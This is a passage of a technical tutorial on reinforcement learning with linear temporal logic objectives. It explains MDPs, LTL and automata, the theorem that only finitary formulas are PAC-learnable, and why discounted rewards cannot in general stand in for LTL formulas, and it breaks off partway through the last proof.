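# Linear temporal logic objectives, discounted reward and the limits of learning from samples

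## Temporal logic, Markov decision processes and what it means to learn a policy

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system should behave over an endless sequence of steps. An LTL formula can require that a robot always avoid a hazard, eventually reach a goal, or keep returning to the goal forever. Amir Pnueli introduced the logic into computer science in the late 1970s to specify and verify concurrent programs, and he received the 1996 Turing Award for it, as Esparza, Rubio and Sickert recount in *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023).

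Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm (the agent, or learner) improves its behaviour by acting in an environment and observing the results. The usual aim is to collect as much numerical reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Researchers have turned to LTL as another way to state what an agent should achieve, mainly because good rewards are hard to write. LTL is difficult to reconcile with discounted reward because a formula can concern the whole infinite future, while discounting gives the distant future almost no weight.

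This section defines the terms needed to understand two results on the limits of reinforcement learning with linear temporal logic (LTL) objectives. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour from a number of samples fixed in advance. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that discounted rewards cannot in general replace LTL formulas when the environment's probabilities are unknown.

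### Environments, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an environment that involves chance. It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A run is an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions.

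A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the history to a probability distribution over the next action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. An MDP and a policy together fix the probability of every finite prefix of a run, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. These products determine a unique probability measure on infinite runs, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. The probability that a run visits some state infinitely often is therefore well defined, even though any single infinite run may have probability zero.

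Suppose now that the agent receives a reward rᵢ at each step i. There are two common ways to turn the endless series of rewards into one number. The discounted sum of a policy is the expected value

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps from now has a weight of about 0.00004. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the whole sum can reach 100, and everything from step 1,000 onwards can add at most about 0.004 to it.

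The limit average is instead

lim inf (t → ∞) of E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ],

the expected reward per step in the long run. (The lower limit is there because under some policies the averages never settle on one value.) Here the opposite holds: bounded rewards in the first million steps have no effect on the result, since their share of the average shrinks to nothing. Both formulas also apply to reward machines, which are reward functions with a finite memory of the past.

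### The operators of temporal logic

LTL formulas speak about propositions, which are statements that are true in some states and false in others. A labelling function maps each state to the propositions that hold there. In what follows, "goal" is the proposition that the agent is at its goal. Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), the logic has four temporal operators:

- X goal (next) holds if the agent is at the goal one step from now.
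- F goal (eventually) holds if the agent is at the goal now or at some later step. Yang and colleagues use it for the Mountain-Car problem, in which a car has to get to the top of a hill.
- G up (always) holds if "up" is true now and at every later step. This is the task in Cart-Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright.
- wait U green (until) holds if "green" becomes true at some step and "wait" is true at every step before it. If the light never turns green, the formula is false, however long the car waits.

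A run satisfies φ U ψ if there is a step k such that the run from step k onward satisfies ψ and the run from every earlier step onward satisfies φ. The formula F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does.

The operators nest, and their order matters. GF goal means that at every step the agent is at the goal or will visit it later, so it visits the goal infinitely often. FG goal means that from some step on the agent stays at the goal forever. A patrol that passes the goal every five minutes forever satisfies GF goal but fails FG goal. Formulas of the form GF goal, called recurring goals, are the main subject here.

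A run either satisfies a formula or does not, and satisfying it sooner or by a wider margin does not count for more. Because the environment is random, we judge a policy by its satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula.

### A hierarchy of formulas

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, built a classification that helps to show how much of a run one must see to know whether it satisfies a formula. They start from a set of finite sequences that count as good and define four classes by which of a run's prefixes (its initial stretches) must belong to that set: all of them, at least one, infinitely many, or all from some point on. Logical combinations give two further classes. Yang and colleagues added one more class at the bottom, for formulas that can be decided from a prefix of fixed length.

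| Class | A run satisfies the formula when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first H steps pass a test, for some fixed H | goal ∧ X goal |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is good | F goal |
| Safety | every prefix is good | G ¬trap |
| Obligation | it meets a logical combination of guarantee and safety conditions | F goal ∧ G ¬trap |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are good | FG goal |
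| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes are good | GF goal |
| Reactivity | it meets a logical combination of recurrence and persistence conditions | GF goal ∧ FG ¬trap |

The finitary class is the overlap of guarantee and safety. Both lie inside obligation, which is the overlap of persistence and recurrence, and reactivity contains all the other classes. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, states the theorem that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, so the table covers all of LTL. (The lecture calls recurrence "response".) He also shows that a formula such as X goal is equivalent both to a safety formula and to a guarantee formula. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, a paper from 2025, identifies the overlap exactly with the formulas whose only temporal operator is X. Manna and Pnueli's paper uses "finitary property" differently, to mean a set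 of finite sequences rather than a class of formulas about infinite runs.

Every formula outside the finitary class is an infinite-horizon formula. The distinction does not depend on how long a task takes. "Goal holds for 100 steps" is finitary, although writing it in plain LTL takes a conjunction of 100 terms. F goal is infinite-horizon because no fixed number of steps without a visit to the goal rules out a later visit, even though a lucky agent may satisfy the formula at once.

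Recurring goals are harder than this in one respect, because no finite observation can show whether GF goal holds. A single visit confirms F goal, and a single step into the trap refutes G ¬trap. With GF goal, however many times the agent has visited the goal, it may never return, and however long it has gone without a visit, it may still visit infinitely often. Manna and Pnueli use this fact to prove that such a property belongs to neither the safety nor the guarantee class.

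### The two-route example

We will return to one small example when discussing each proposal. An agent starts in a state labeled "goal" and chooses once between two routes. The slow route repeatedly passes through four ordinary states and then another goal state, so the agent visits a goal state at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on forever. On the fast route, the agent visits a goal state at every step from 0 until the route breaks, which happens with probability b = 0.001 after each visit. After the break, the agent never visits a goal state again. The MDP has eight states: the start, five states in the slow loop, one fast goal state that leads back to itself with probability 0.999, and a broken state that the agent cannot leave.

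Every run on the slow route satisfies GF goal, so its satisfaction probability is 1. A run on the fast route satisfies GF goal only if the route never breaks. The probability that nothing has broken after n visits is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 visits, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the fast route's satisfaction probability is 0. An agent that picks the fast route with probability x has a satisfaction probability of 1 − x, so the best policy is to always take the slow route.

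Yet the fast route yields 1/b = 1,000 visits on average before it breaks, and its expected number of visits exceeds that of the slow route for almost the first 5,000 steps. Someone who watched both routes only briefly would probably recommend the fast one.

Two papers give similar examples. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) remarks that certain progress every ten steps is better than progress at every step with a 50% risk of none at all. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) compares a sure visit every second step with a gamble that either fails at once or yields a visit at every step forever. In both cases the agent takes the risk only once, and the risky choice keeps a positive satisfaction probability. In the two-route example, the agent takes a small risk at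 every visit on the fast route, so that route's satisfaction probability is exactly 0.

### From a formula to an automaton and a product

A learning algorithm needs a signal of progress during a run. This signal usually comes from an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run's labels in order and changes state as it reads. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often.

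A Büchi automaton with two states is enough for the formula GF goal. It moves to the accepting state whenever it reads a label that contains "goal", and to the other state otherwise. It therefore visits the accepting state infinitely often exactly when the agent visits the goal infinitely often.

Some formulas, such as FG goal, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, meaning one whose current state and latest input always determine its next state. Deterministic Rabin automata exist for every LTL formula, but in the worst case their size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and Esparza and colleagues note that no general construction can avoid this. A popular compromise is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which leaves some guesses to the agent. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, for a task like FG goal, the automaton stays in its initial state until the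 agent chooses to jump to the accepting state, which is an extra action for the agent to learn about. The jump is in effect a bet that the agent will stay at the goal from then on, because leaving the goal afterwards sends the automaton into a dead end.

The next step is to run the MDP and the automaton together. A state of this product is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When an action takes the environment from s to s′, the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves from q to q′, so the pair (s, q) becomes (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′). The automaton adds no randomness, and a learner that has the full automaton can simulate the product without knowing P, by acting in the real environment and updating q itself. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this as the method of most existing work,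 which translates the formula into an automaton, builds the product and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on it.

The product adds little in the two-route example, because the label of the current state already determines the state of the automaton. The benefit is clearer in an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), in which a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. The road is the same environment state before and after the visit, but the right action differs. The automaton counts the visits (none, one, more than one), so the road becomes three states in the product, and a memoryless policy on the product can act correctly.

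We still need to determine which parts of the product an agent should aim for. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that those actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, describe a maximal end component, one that no larger end component contains, as a region where the agent can remain forever. End components are useful because, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Each end component also has a policy that, with probability 1, stays inside it and visits all its states infinitely often.

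For GF goal, an end component is good if it contains a goal state. Once the agent is in a good end component, it can satisfy the formula with certainty, and a run that never settles in one fails the formula (leaving aside events of probability zero). Maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula therefore reduces to maximizing the probability of reaching a good end component. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the set of states from which success is certain depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

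That last qualification matters in the two-route example. The slow loop is an end component with a goal state, and the broken state is an end component without one. The fast goal state belongs to no end component, because its only action leads out with probability b. If b were exactly 0, the fast state would be a good end component and the fast route would have satisfaction probability 1, but for any b above 0, even one in a billion, that probability is 0.

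### What counts as learning

An agent in reinforcement learning knows the states, the actions and the starting state, but not the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues model its access to the environment as a simulator with two functions. One resets the environment to s₀, and the other takes an action and returns a next state drawn from P. Yang and colleagues also consider a setting in which the agent can sample a transition from any state without first having to reach it.

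We define an objective as any function that assigns a number to each run, so that we can compare reward and logic on equal terms. The discounted sum is one such function. An LTL formula gives another, which is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is the expected number its runs receive, which for a formula is the probability of satisfying it. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable. In the two-route example with GF goal and ε = 0.1, a policy is ε-optimal exactly when it takes the fast route with probability at most 0.1.

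Since samples are random, a learner can always be unlucky, and no algorithm can promise a good policy every time. The standard demand is that the result be probably approximately correct (PAC). In the version that Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) use in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, an objective is PAC-learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function C with the following property. For every ε > 0, every δ between 0 and 1 and every environment, the algorithm takes fewer than

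C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|)

samples and then, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs an ε-optimal policy. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The function C may also depend on the objective itself, for example on the discount factor or the formula.

This list excludes the transition probabilities because the learner is not given them, so it could not use a bound that depended on them to determine when to stop. In the two-route example, b is one of these probabilities, so a guarantee for "any environment with eight states and two actions" has to cover b = 0.001, b = 0.000001 and b = 0 with the same number of samples.

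Definitions differ in detail. The 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues requires C to be a polynomial. Their later paper drops this requirement because it is concerned with whether an objective can be learned at all, rather than how quickly. Alur and colleagues let the learner continue forever and bound the number of times its current policy is not ε-optimal. In all of these definitions, the bound cannot depend on P. Discounted reward and the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps can be learned under all of them.

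A weaker requirement is convergence in the limit, which means that, with probability 1, the value of the learner's current policy approaches the best achievable value as the number of samples goes to infinity. The policy may still be poor after any given number of samples. Chang and Bansal consider a guarantee of this kind close to the best one can hope for with LTL objectives in an unknown environment.

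## Why no fixed number of samples suffices for an infinite-horizon formula

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A PAC guarantee is therefore possible for "be at the goal now and at the next step", but not for F goal, G ¬trap, GF goal or any other infinite-horizon formula.

The impossibility half of the theorem holds even for a learner that can sample transitions from any state and whose policy may randomise and depend on the whole history. It therefore also holds for ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which have less freedom.

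### Two environments that differ in one place

The proof begins with the formula F good and two small MDPs, M₁ and M₂. Both have a start state, a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the good or bad state. In the start state, the agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂. Either action moves the agent out of the start state with a small probability p and otherwise has no effect.

| Action in the start state | In M₁ | In M₂ |
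|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to good with probability p, otherwise stay | to bad with probability p, otherwise stay |
| a₂ | to bad with probability p, otherwise stay | to good with probability p, otherwise stay |

The best policy always takes a₁ in M₁ and always takes a₂ in M₂. In both cases the agent reaches the good state with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep trying forever. With p = 0.001 this takes 1,000 steps on average, but F good only requires the agent to reach the good state eventually.

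The learner does not know which of the two environments it is in. A single exit from the start state is enough to identify the environment, because a₁ can lead to good, and a₂ to bad, only in M₁. Until an exit occurs, every action sampled in the start state has no effect, and such samples are equally likely in both environments.

### The bound, step by step

Yang and colleagues turn this observation into a lower bound on the number of samples N.

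1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in M₁ and M₂ add up to 1. The agent leaves the start state eventually with probability 1, and until it does, the policy behaves identically in both environments. The action at the moment of exit decides the outcome. If that action is a₁ with probability x, the policy has value x in M₁ and 1 − x in M₂.
2. The best value is 1 in both environments, so an ε-optimal policy needs a value of at least 1 − ε. If ε is below 1/2, no policy reaches that value in both.
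3. Suppose that the N samples contain no exit. The learner's output then has the same distribution in M₁ and M₂. Let ζ₁ and ζ₂ be the probabilities that this output is ε-optimal in M₁ and in M₂. By step 2 no single output succeeds in both, so ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1, and the smaller of the two is at most 1/2.
4. Each sample shows an exit with probability at most p. The probability that N samples show none is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
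5. In the environment with the smaller ζ, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ, so (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ.

Taking logarithms gives N log(1 − p) ≤ log(2δ). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound has these values:

| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
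| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 2.3/p. It goes to infinity as p approaches 0, while both MDPs still have three states and two actions. So no function of 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|, polynomial or not, can stay above the bound for every p.

The same calculation applies when the number of samples is fixed first. Suppose someone claims that one million samples are enough to guarantee success. If p is 10⁻⁸, there is a 99% chance that those samples contain no exit, so the learner fails with probability at least 49.5% in at least one of the two environments.

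The accuracy ε does not appear in the bound, so finding a policy within 0.49 of the best is no easier than finding one within 0.01. The confidence δ does appear, and the bound drops to zero at δ = 1/2 because a learner can toss a coin between "always a₁" and "always a₂" and be right half the time. Guessing is less likely to succeed with more actions. If only one of m actions leads to the good state and the rest lead to the bad one, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/m.

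For this pair, the bound is also exact, up to rounding. A learner that knows it is in M₁ or M₂ can sample a₁ in the start state N times. If it sees an exit, it can tell which environment it is in, and otherwise it tosses a coin. It fails with probability ½(1 − p)ᴺ. The task is therefore not especially demanding for any given p, but the learner cannot work out how many samples to take. It could sample until the first exit, which takes 1/p samples on average and always gives the right answer in M₁ and M₂. But in a third environment, where neither action ever leaves the start state, it would never stop.

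Discounted reward avoids the problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the good state, with γ = 0.99. If p is one in a million, even the best policy has an expected discounted reward of only about 0.0001. For ε = 0.01, every policy is then ε-optimal, including the one that always takes the wrong action. The choice of action can change the discounted sum by more than ε only when exits are common enough for the learner to observe. F good counts an exit fully however late it comes, so the right choice can depend on an event too rare to appear in the data.

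### Uncommittable words

So far the bound concerns F good. To carry it over to every infinite-horizon formula, Yang and colleagues look for a pattern of labels that can repeat for any length of time without settling whether the formula is true. They call the resulting infinite sequence an uncommittable word. (A word here is a sequence of labels, one for each step.)

The definition uses four finite words. Start with w_a, then repeat w_b forever, and suppose that this infinite word satisfies the formula φ. It is an uncommittable accepting word if there are finite words w_c and w_d such that the word

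w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d repeated forever

violates φ for every i = 0, 1, 2, and so on. An uncommittable rejecting word is the mirror image: repeating w_b forever violates φ, and switching to w_c and w_d satisfies it, however late the switch comes.

The formula GF goal has uncommittable words of both kinds. For the accepting kind, let w_b be one step at the goal and w_d one step away from it, and leave w_a and w_c empty. Staying at the goal forever satisfies the formula, but leaving it for good makes the formula false, no matter how many visits came before. The fast route of the two-route example produces this type of sequence, with some number of visits followed by none. For the rejecting kind, swap w_b and w_d. An agent that never visits the goal violates the formula, but at any moment it could start visiting at every step and satisfy it.

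| Formula | Repeated part | Verdict if it repeats forever | Continuation that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | not at the goal | false | one visit to the goal |
| G ¬trap | not in the trap | true | one step into the trap |
| GF goal | at the goal | true | away from the goal forever |
| GF goal | not at the goal | false | at the goal forever |
| FG goal | at the goal | true | away from the goal forever |

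An uncommittable word yields a new pair of MDPs, M₁ and M₂. The agent first passes through states with the labels of w_a and then enters a loop with the labels of w_b. Its action matters only in the last state of the loop. From there it returns to the start of the loop with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it leaves for a good region or a bad region. As before, M₁ and M₂ differ only in which action leads to which region.

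If the word is accepting, the labels in the good region repeat w_b forever, while those in the bad region run through w_c and then repeat w_d forever. A run that enters the good region satisfies φ, and one that enters the bad region violates it, however many times the agent went round the loop. If the word is rejecting, the two regions exchange labels. In both cases the probability of satisfying φ equals the probability of reaching the good region, because the agent stays in the loop forever with probability 0. The five steps above apply unchanged and give the same bound on N. The number of states depends on the lengths of the four words, and therefore on the formula, but not on p.

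For GF goal and its accepting word, the construction relabels the original three-state MDPs so that the start and good states are goal states and the bad state is not. The agent is at the goal at every step while it waits. Eventually one of its actions either secures the goal forever or loses it forever. A learner can visit the goal a million times in a row and still have no evidence about which action secures it and which loses it.

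It remains to show that every infinite-horizon formula has an uncommittable word. For this, Yang and colleagues use the fact that every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton. A cycle in this automaton is accepting if a run that repeats it forever satisfies the formula, and rejecting otherwise.

If a formula is outside the guarantee class, its automaton has a path from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one. Suppose there were no such path. Then the formula would be certain to be true once a run touched an accepting cycle. Every run that satisfies the formula touches one, so a finite prefix would be enough to confirm it. That would make it a guarantee formula, which contradicts the assumption. (If the automaton has no reachable accepting cycle, the formula is always false, and hence finitary.) The route to the accepting cycle gives w_a, the accepting cycle gives w_b, the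 path from there to the rejecting cycle gives w_c, and the rejecting cycle gives w_d.

The same argument with accepting and rejecting exchanged shows that every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejecting word. The finitary formulas are those in both classes, so an infinite-horizon formula lies outside at least one of them and therefore has an uncommittable word. A finitary formula has none, because once the repetitions of w_b reach past its horizon, no continuation can change whether the word satisfies the formula.

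### Finitary formulas as a way out

The positive half of the theorem gives a learner for every finitary formula. Let H be the number of steps that determine whether the formula is true. Yang and colleagues compile the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads the labels and reaches an accepting state if the formula is true. The automaton has no cycles except at its end states, and its longest path has length H.

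The learner then works on the product of the environment and this automaton. It receives a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters the accepting state, and no other reward. The total reward of a run, without discounting, is therefore 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it fails, so the expected total is the satisfaction probability. No reward can arrive after step H. The task has become an ordinary one with a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. Yang and colleagues use one called ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), which Christoph Dann and co-authors published in 2019. If the automaton has D states, the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

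( |S| D |A| H³ / ε² + |S|² D² |A| H⁴ / ε ) · log(1/δ),

ignoring further logarithmic factors. D can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but it is a constant once the formula is fixed. The transition probabilities do not appear anywhere.

M₁ and M₂ are consistent with this result. For the formula "reach the good state within 1,000 steps" with p equal to one in a million, the best policy succeeds with probability of about 0.001, so every policy is good enough when ε = 0.01. A deadline has the same effect here as discounting, because the learner no longer has to get rare events right.

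Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, illustrates the difference between infinite-horizon and finitary objectives with a robot on a grid. The objective "reach the goal and never step on water" is infinite-horizon and not PAC-learnable. If the robot has 15 steps to reach the goal while avoiding water, the task becomes finitary, and a reward of 1 for success within those steps captures it exactly. In Yang's construction, each state of the new MDP records a sequence of 15 grid positions, which is simple but makes the state space very large. An automaton that counts the steps and tracks whether the robot has reached the goal or touched water would be much smaller.

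Several specification languages make such tasks easier to write. Yang and colleagues mention Bounded LTL, which David Henriques and co-authors used for reinforcement learning in 2012, and a language by Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani for tasks of fixed length. Both have PAC learners because their formulas translate into finitary LTL.

For a recurring goal, the natural first attempt is to put a deadline on each return. In the two-route example one could demand that, at every step, the agent is at the goal or will be there within the next four steps:

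G (goal ∨ X goal ∨ XX goal ∨ XXX goal ∨ XXXX goal).

The slow route satisfies this formula with probability 1 and the fast route with probability 0, as with GF goal. But the formula still begins with G, so the deadline limits the length of each wait but not the number of waits. Five steps without a visit refute the formula, which makes it a safety formula, but no finite stretch of good behaviour confirms it. "At the goal forever" is again an uncommittable accepting word, and the theorem applies in full.

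A finitary version needs a total horizon as well. Suppose the demand applies only at steps 0 to T − 1, so that the first T + 4 steps determine whether it is met. The slow route still satisfies it with certainty. The fast route satisfies it if the agent is still visiting the goal at step T − 1, which has probability 0.999ᵀ⁻¹.

| T | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 36.8% |
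| 5,000 | 100% | 0.7% |

The slow route is better for every T above 1, so the finitary formula ranks the routes correctly. But a PAC learner is guaranteed only to return an ε-optimal policy. With ε = 0.1, it may return the fast route for any T up to 106, even though that route is certain to fail the original goal. If the chance of a break were one in a million per visit instead of one in a thousand, the fast route would be acceptable for T up to about 105,000. Whoever sets T therefore has to guess how rare the relevant failures are, which is information the learner does not have.

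Choosing a very large T to be safe greatly increases the sample bound. The automaton has to count the steps, so D and H both grow in proportion to T. When T is large, a tenfold increase multiplies the first term of the bound by about 10,000 and the second by about a million. This is only an upper bound, and a learner designed for this task might need far fewer samples.

### A concurrent theorem about safety

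While Yang and colleagues' paper was under review, Alur and colleagues published a similar result, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their counterexample also has two environments that look alike, but in theirs the agent chooses between two places to stay, one of which is slightly unsafe.

The agent starts in a safe state. Action a₁ keeps it there, and action a₂ takes it to another safe state, where it remains unless it fails. In the first environment, the starting state never fails, while the other state fails with a small probability b at each step. The second environment swaps these failure probabilities. The agent should stay in the starting state forever in the first environment and leave immediately in the second. If no failure occurs, a policy that is ε-optimal in the first environment, with ε below 1/2, stays in the starting state forever with probability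 at least 1 − ε. It therefore fails in the second environment with probability at least 1 − ε.

Alur and colleagues' definition limits how many of the learner's successive policies may fail to be ε-optimal, so the proof has to count such policies. To refute a proposed limit N, they consider the first K = 2N + 1 policies and choose b small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, no failure occurs in K samples. For N = 1,000, b = 0.00005 is small enough. They then run the learner in a third environment, where nothing ever fails.

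Suppose that in each flawed environment, with probability at least 0.9, at most N of the learner's policies are wrong. Then with probability at least 0.8, at most N are wrong and the learner observes no failure. Such histories are at least as likely in the flawless environment. So in the flawless environment, with probability at least 0.8, at most N of the first K policies are wrong for the first flawed environment, and the same holds for the second. These two probabilities add up to more than 1, so both events must sometimes occur together. But they cannot when K = 2N + 1, because every policy is wrong for at least one of the flawed environments, and so more than N policies must be wrong for the same environment.

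This construction is close to the two-route example. That example would be easy for a learner that knew the slow loop could not break, because the slow route is optimal for every value of b. A PAC learner does not know this, so its guarantee must also cover an environment in which the fast route lasts forever and one transition in the slow loop leads to the broken state with probability b. There, an agent that takes the fast route with probability x has a satisfaction probability of x, compared with 1 − x in the original. Until the learner sees a break, it has no sound basis for preferring either route. The bound is the same as before, with b in place of p, so for b = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 the learner needs at least 2,302 samples.

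Yang and colleagues compare the two theorems in an appendix. The main difference is that Alur and colleagues give one safety specification that no algorithm can learn, while Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for each infinite-horizon formula. The single specification rules out an algorithm for the whole class, but leaves open whether some other infinite-horizon formula might be learnable. By covering every such formula, Yang and colleagues find the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas.

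The papers also differ in two less important ways. Alur and colleagues define safety more narrowly, as the requirement that the labels always stay within a permitted set, and they do not cover learners that can sample any state. Yang and colleagues expect that each proof would still hold under the other paper's definitions.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is smaller. They paired each of five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with each of three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA), for a total of 15 algorithms. They ran all of them in a modified version of Mungojerrie, a software toolbox for reinforcement learning with temporal logic.

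The first test environment was one of the two three-state MDPs, where the task was to reach the good state. Yang and colleagues used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. For each combination, they ran the algorithm repeatedly to estimate how often it returned a policy within ε = 0.1 of optimal, stopping when the estimate's standard deviation was at most 0.01.

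The second environment was a grid with traps, where the agent has to reach a goal cell. Each move fails with probability p and leaves the agent where it is, so a higher p makes exploration slower. The values of p ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The sample sizes ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, and up to 150,000 for algorithms that had not converged by then.

For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. In the three-state environment, a smaller p shifted the curve towards larger sample sizes. Yang and colleagues plot this in the main text for Q-learning with one reward scheme and report similar results for the other algorithms and the grid. A user who does not know p cannot tell which curve applies, and so cannot tell when the success rate has reached 90%.

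They write that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate "grows exponentially" as p decreases, but this needs a correction. The five values of p are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about 3.2 times smaller than the one before. A quantity proportional to 1/p therefore grows by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, which is exponential in the number of steps but only linear in 1/p. The theoretical bound is also roughly proportional to 1/p. For a 90% success rate (δ = 0.1), it is 16 samples at p = 0.1, 161 at p = 0.01 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

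If the number of samples required grew exponentially in 1/p, for example by doubling each time 1/p rose by 10, it would double 99 times between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001. Yet Yang and colleagues report settings under which all the algorithms converged within 100,000 samples. The algorithms may well need more samples than the bound, perhaps in proportion to some higher power of 1/p, but the experiment gives no reason to think the growth is exponential.

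The experiment illustrates the theorem but adds little support for it, because the proof covers every possible algorithm and the experiment tests only fifteen, all with a common design. The results do confirm that the dependence on p already appears at moderate values of p, in an environment with only three states.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold in all environments at once. In M₁ and M₂ with p = 0.001, a few thousand samples are enough to find the right action with high confidence, and for any other fixed p above 0 some finite number is enough too. Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities is one way to restore a guarantee, because the learner could then calculate a sufficient number of samples in advance.

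Algorithms can still do well on familiar tasks without contradicting the theorem. For example, balancing a pole forever is an infinite-horizon objective, and Yang notes that many algorithms do well on the standard Cart-Pole benchmark. But they have no guarantee for arbitrary environments, such as Yang's example of a planet with unknown laws of physics.

One can also keep the formula and require less of the algorithm. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger (2019) for guarantee formulas, which runs for a given time and then returns a policy and the ε it has established. That ε may be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy, but the user still learns how tight a bound the data support.

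The theorem does not exclude convergence in the limit. In M₁ and M₂, a learner can converge by trying both actions until the first exit, which shows which action to take. That exit occurs with probability 1, but we cannot say in advance when.

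## Why a fixed discount factor can reward the wrong policy

A learner can be sure of a near-optimal policy for discounted reward after a number of samples fixed in advance, but not for an infinite-horizon formula. A standard algorithm can maximise a discounted reward in place of the formula, but this works only if the policy that earns the most reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward can ensure this when the transition probabilities are unknown, even for the formula F goal.

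### What a translation has to do

An optimality-preserving translation is a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, starting state, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities P, and returns a new objective. For every P, any policy that is optimal for the new objective must also be optimal for the formula. A policy that is optimal for the formula need not be optimal for the new objective. For example, if several policies satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability, only the quickest of them may be optimal for the new objective.

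Translation is hard because the designer has to fix the reward and the discount factor before knowing the environment. If the procedure were given P, the task would be trivial, because it could compute an optimal policy for the formula and then give the agent a reward of 1 for every step that follows that policy.

The theorem concerns the objective F goal ("eventually reach the goal"). It states that, for a certain choice of states, actions, starting state and labels, no reward machine and discount factor γ work for all transition probabilities P. For every such pair, there is some P under which a policy is optimal for the reward but not for F goal.

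### The proof

The environment has four states: a start, a goal, a waiting state and a dead state. The agent can never leave the goal or the dead state, and it makes only one choice, at the start:

- The gamble leads to the goal with probability c and otherwise to the dead state.
- The patient action leads to the waiting state. From there the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step and otherwise keeps waiting.

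For any q above 0, the patient action satisfies F goal with probability 1. The gamble satisfies it with probability c.

Suppose a fixed reward and discount factor preserve optimality for every c and q. We can rescale the reward, without changing the optimal policies, so that it is between 0 and 1 at each step. The initial assumption then leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. Set c = 1 and q = 0, so that the gamble always reaches the goal and the patient action never does. Let G be the discounted reward for going straight to the goal and staying there, and W the discounted reward for waiting forever. The reward has to prefer the gamble, so G exceeds W by some gap d > 0.
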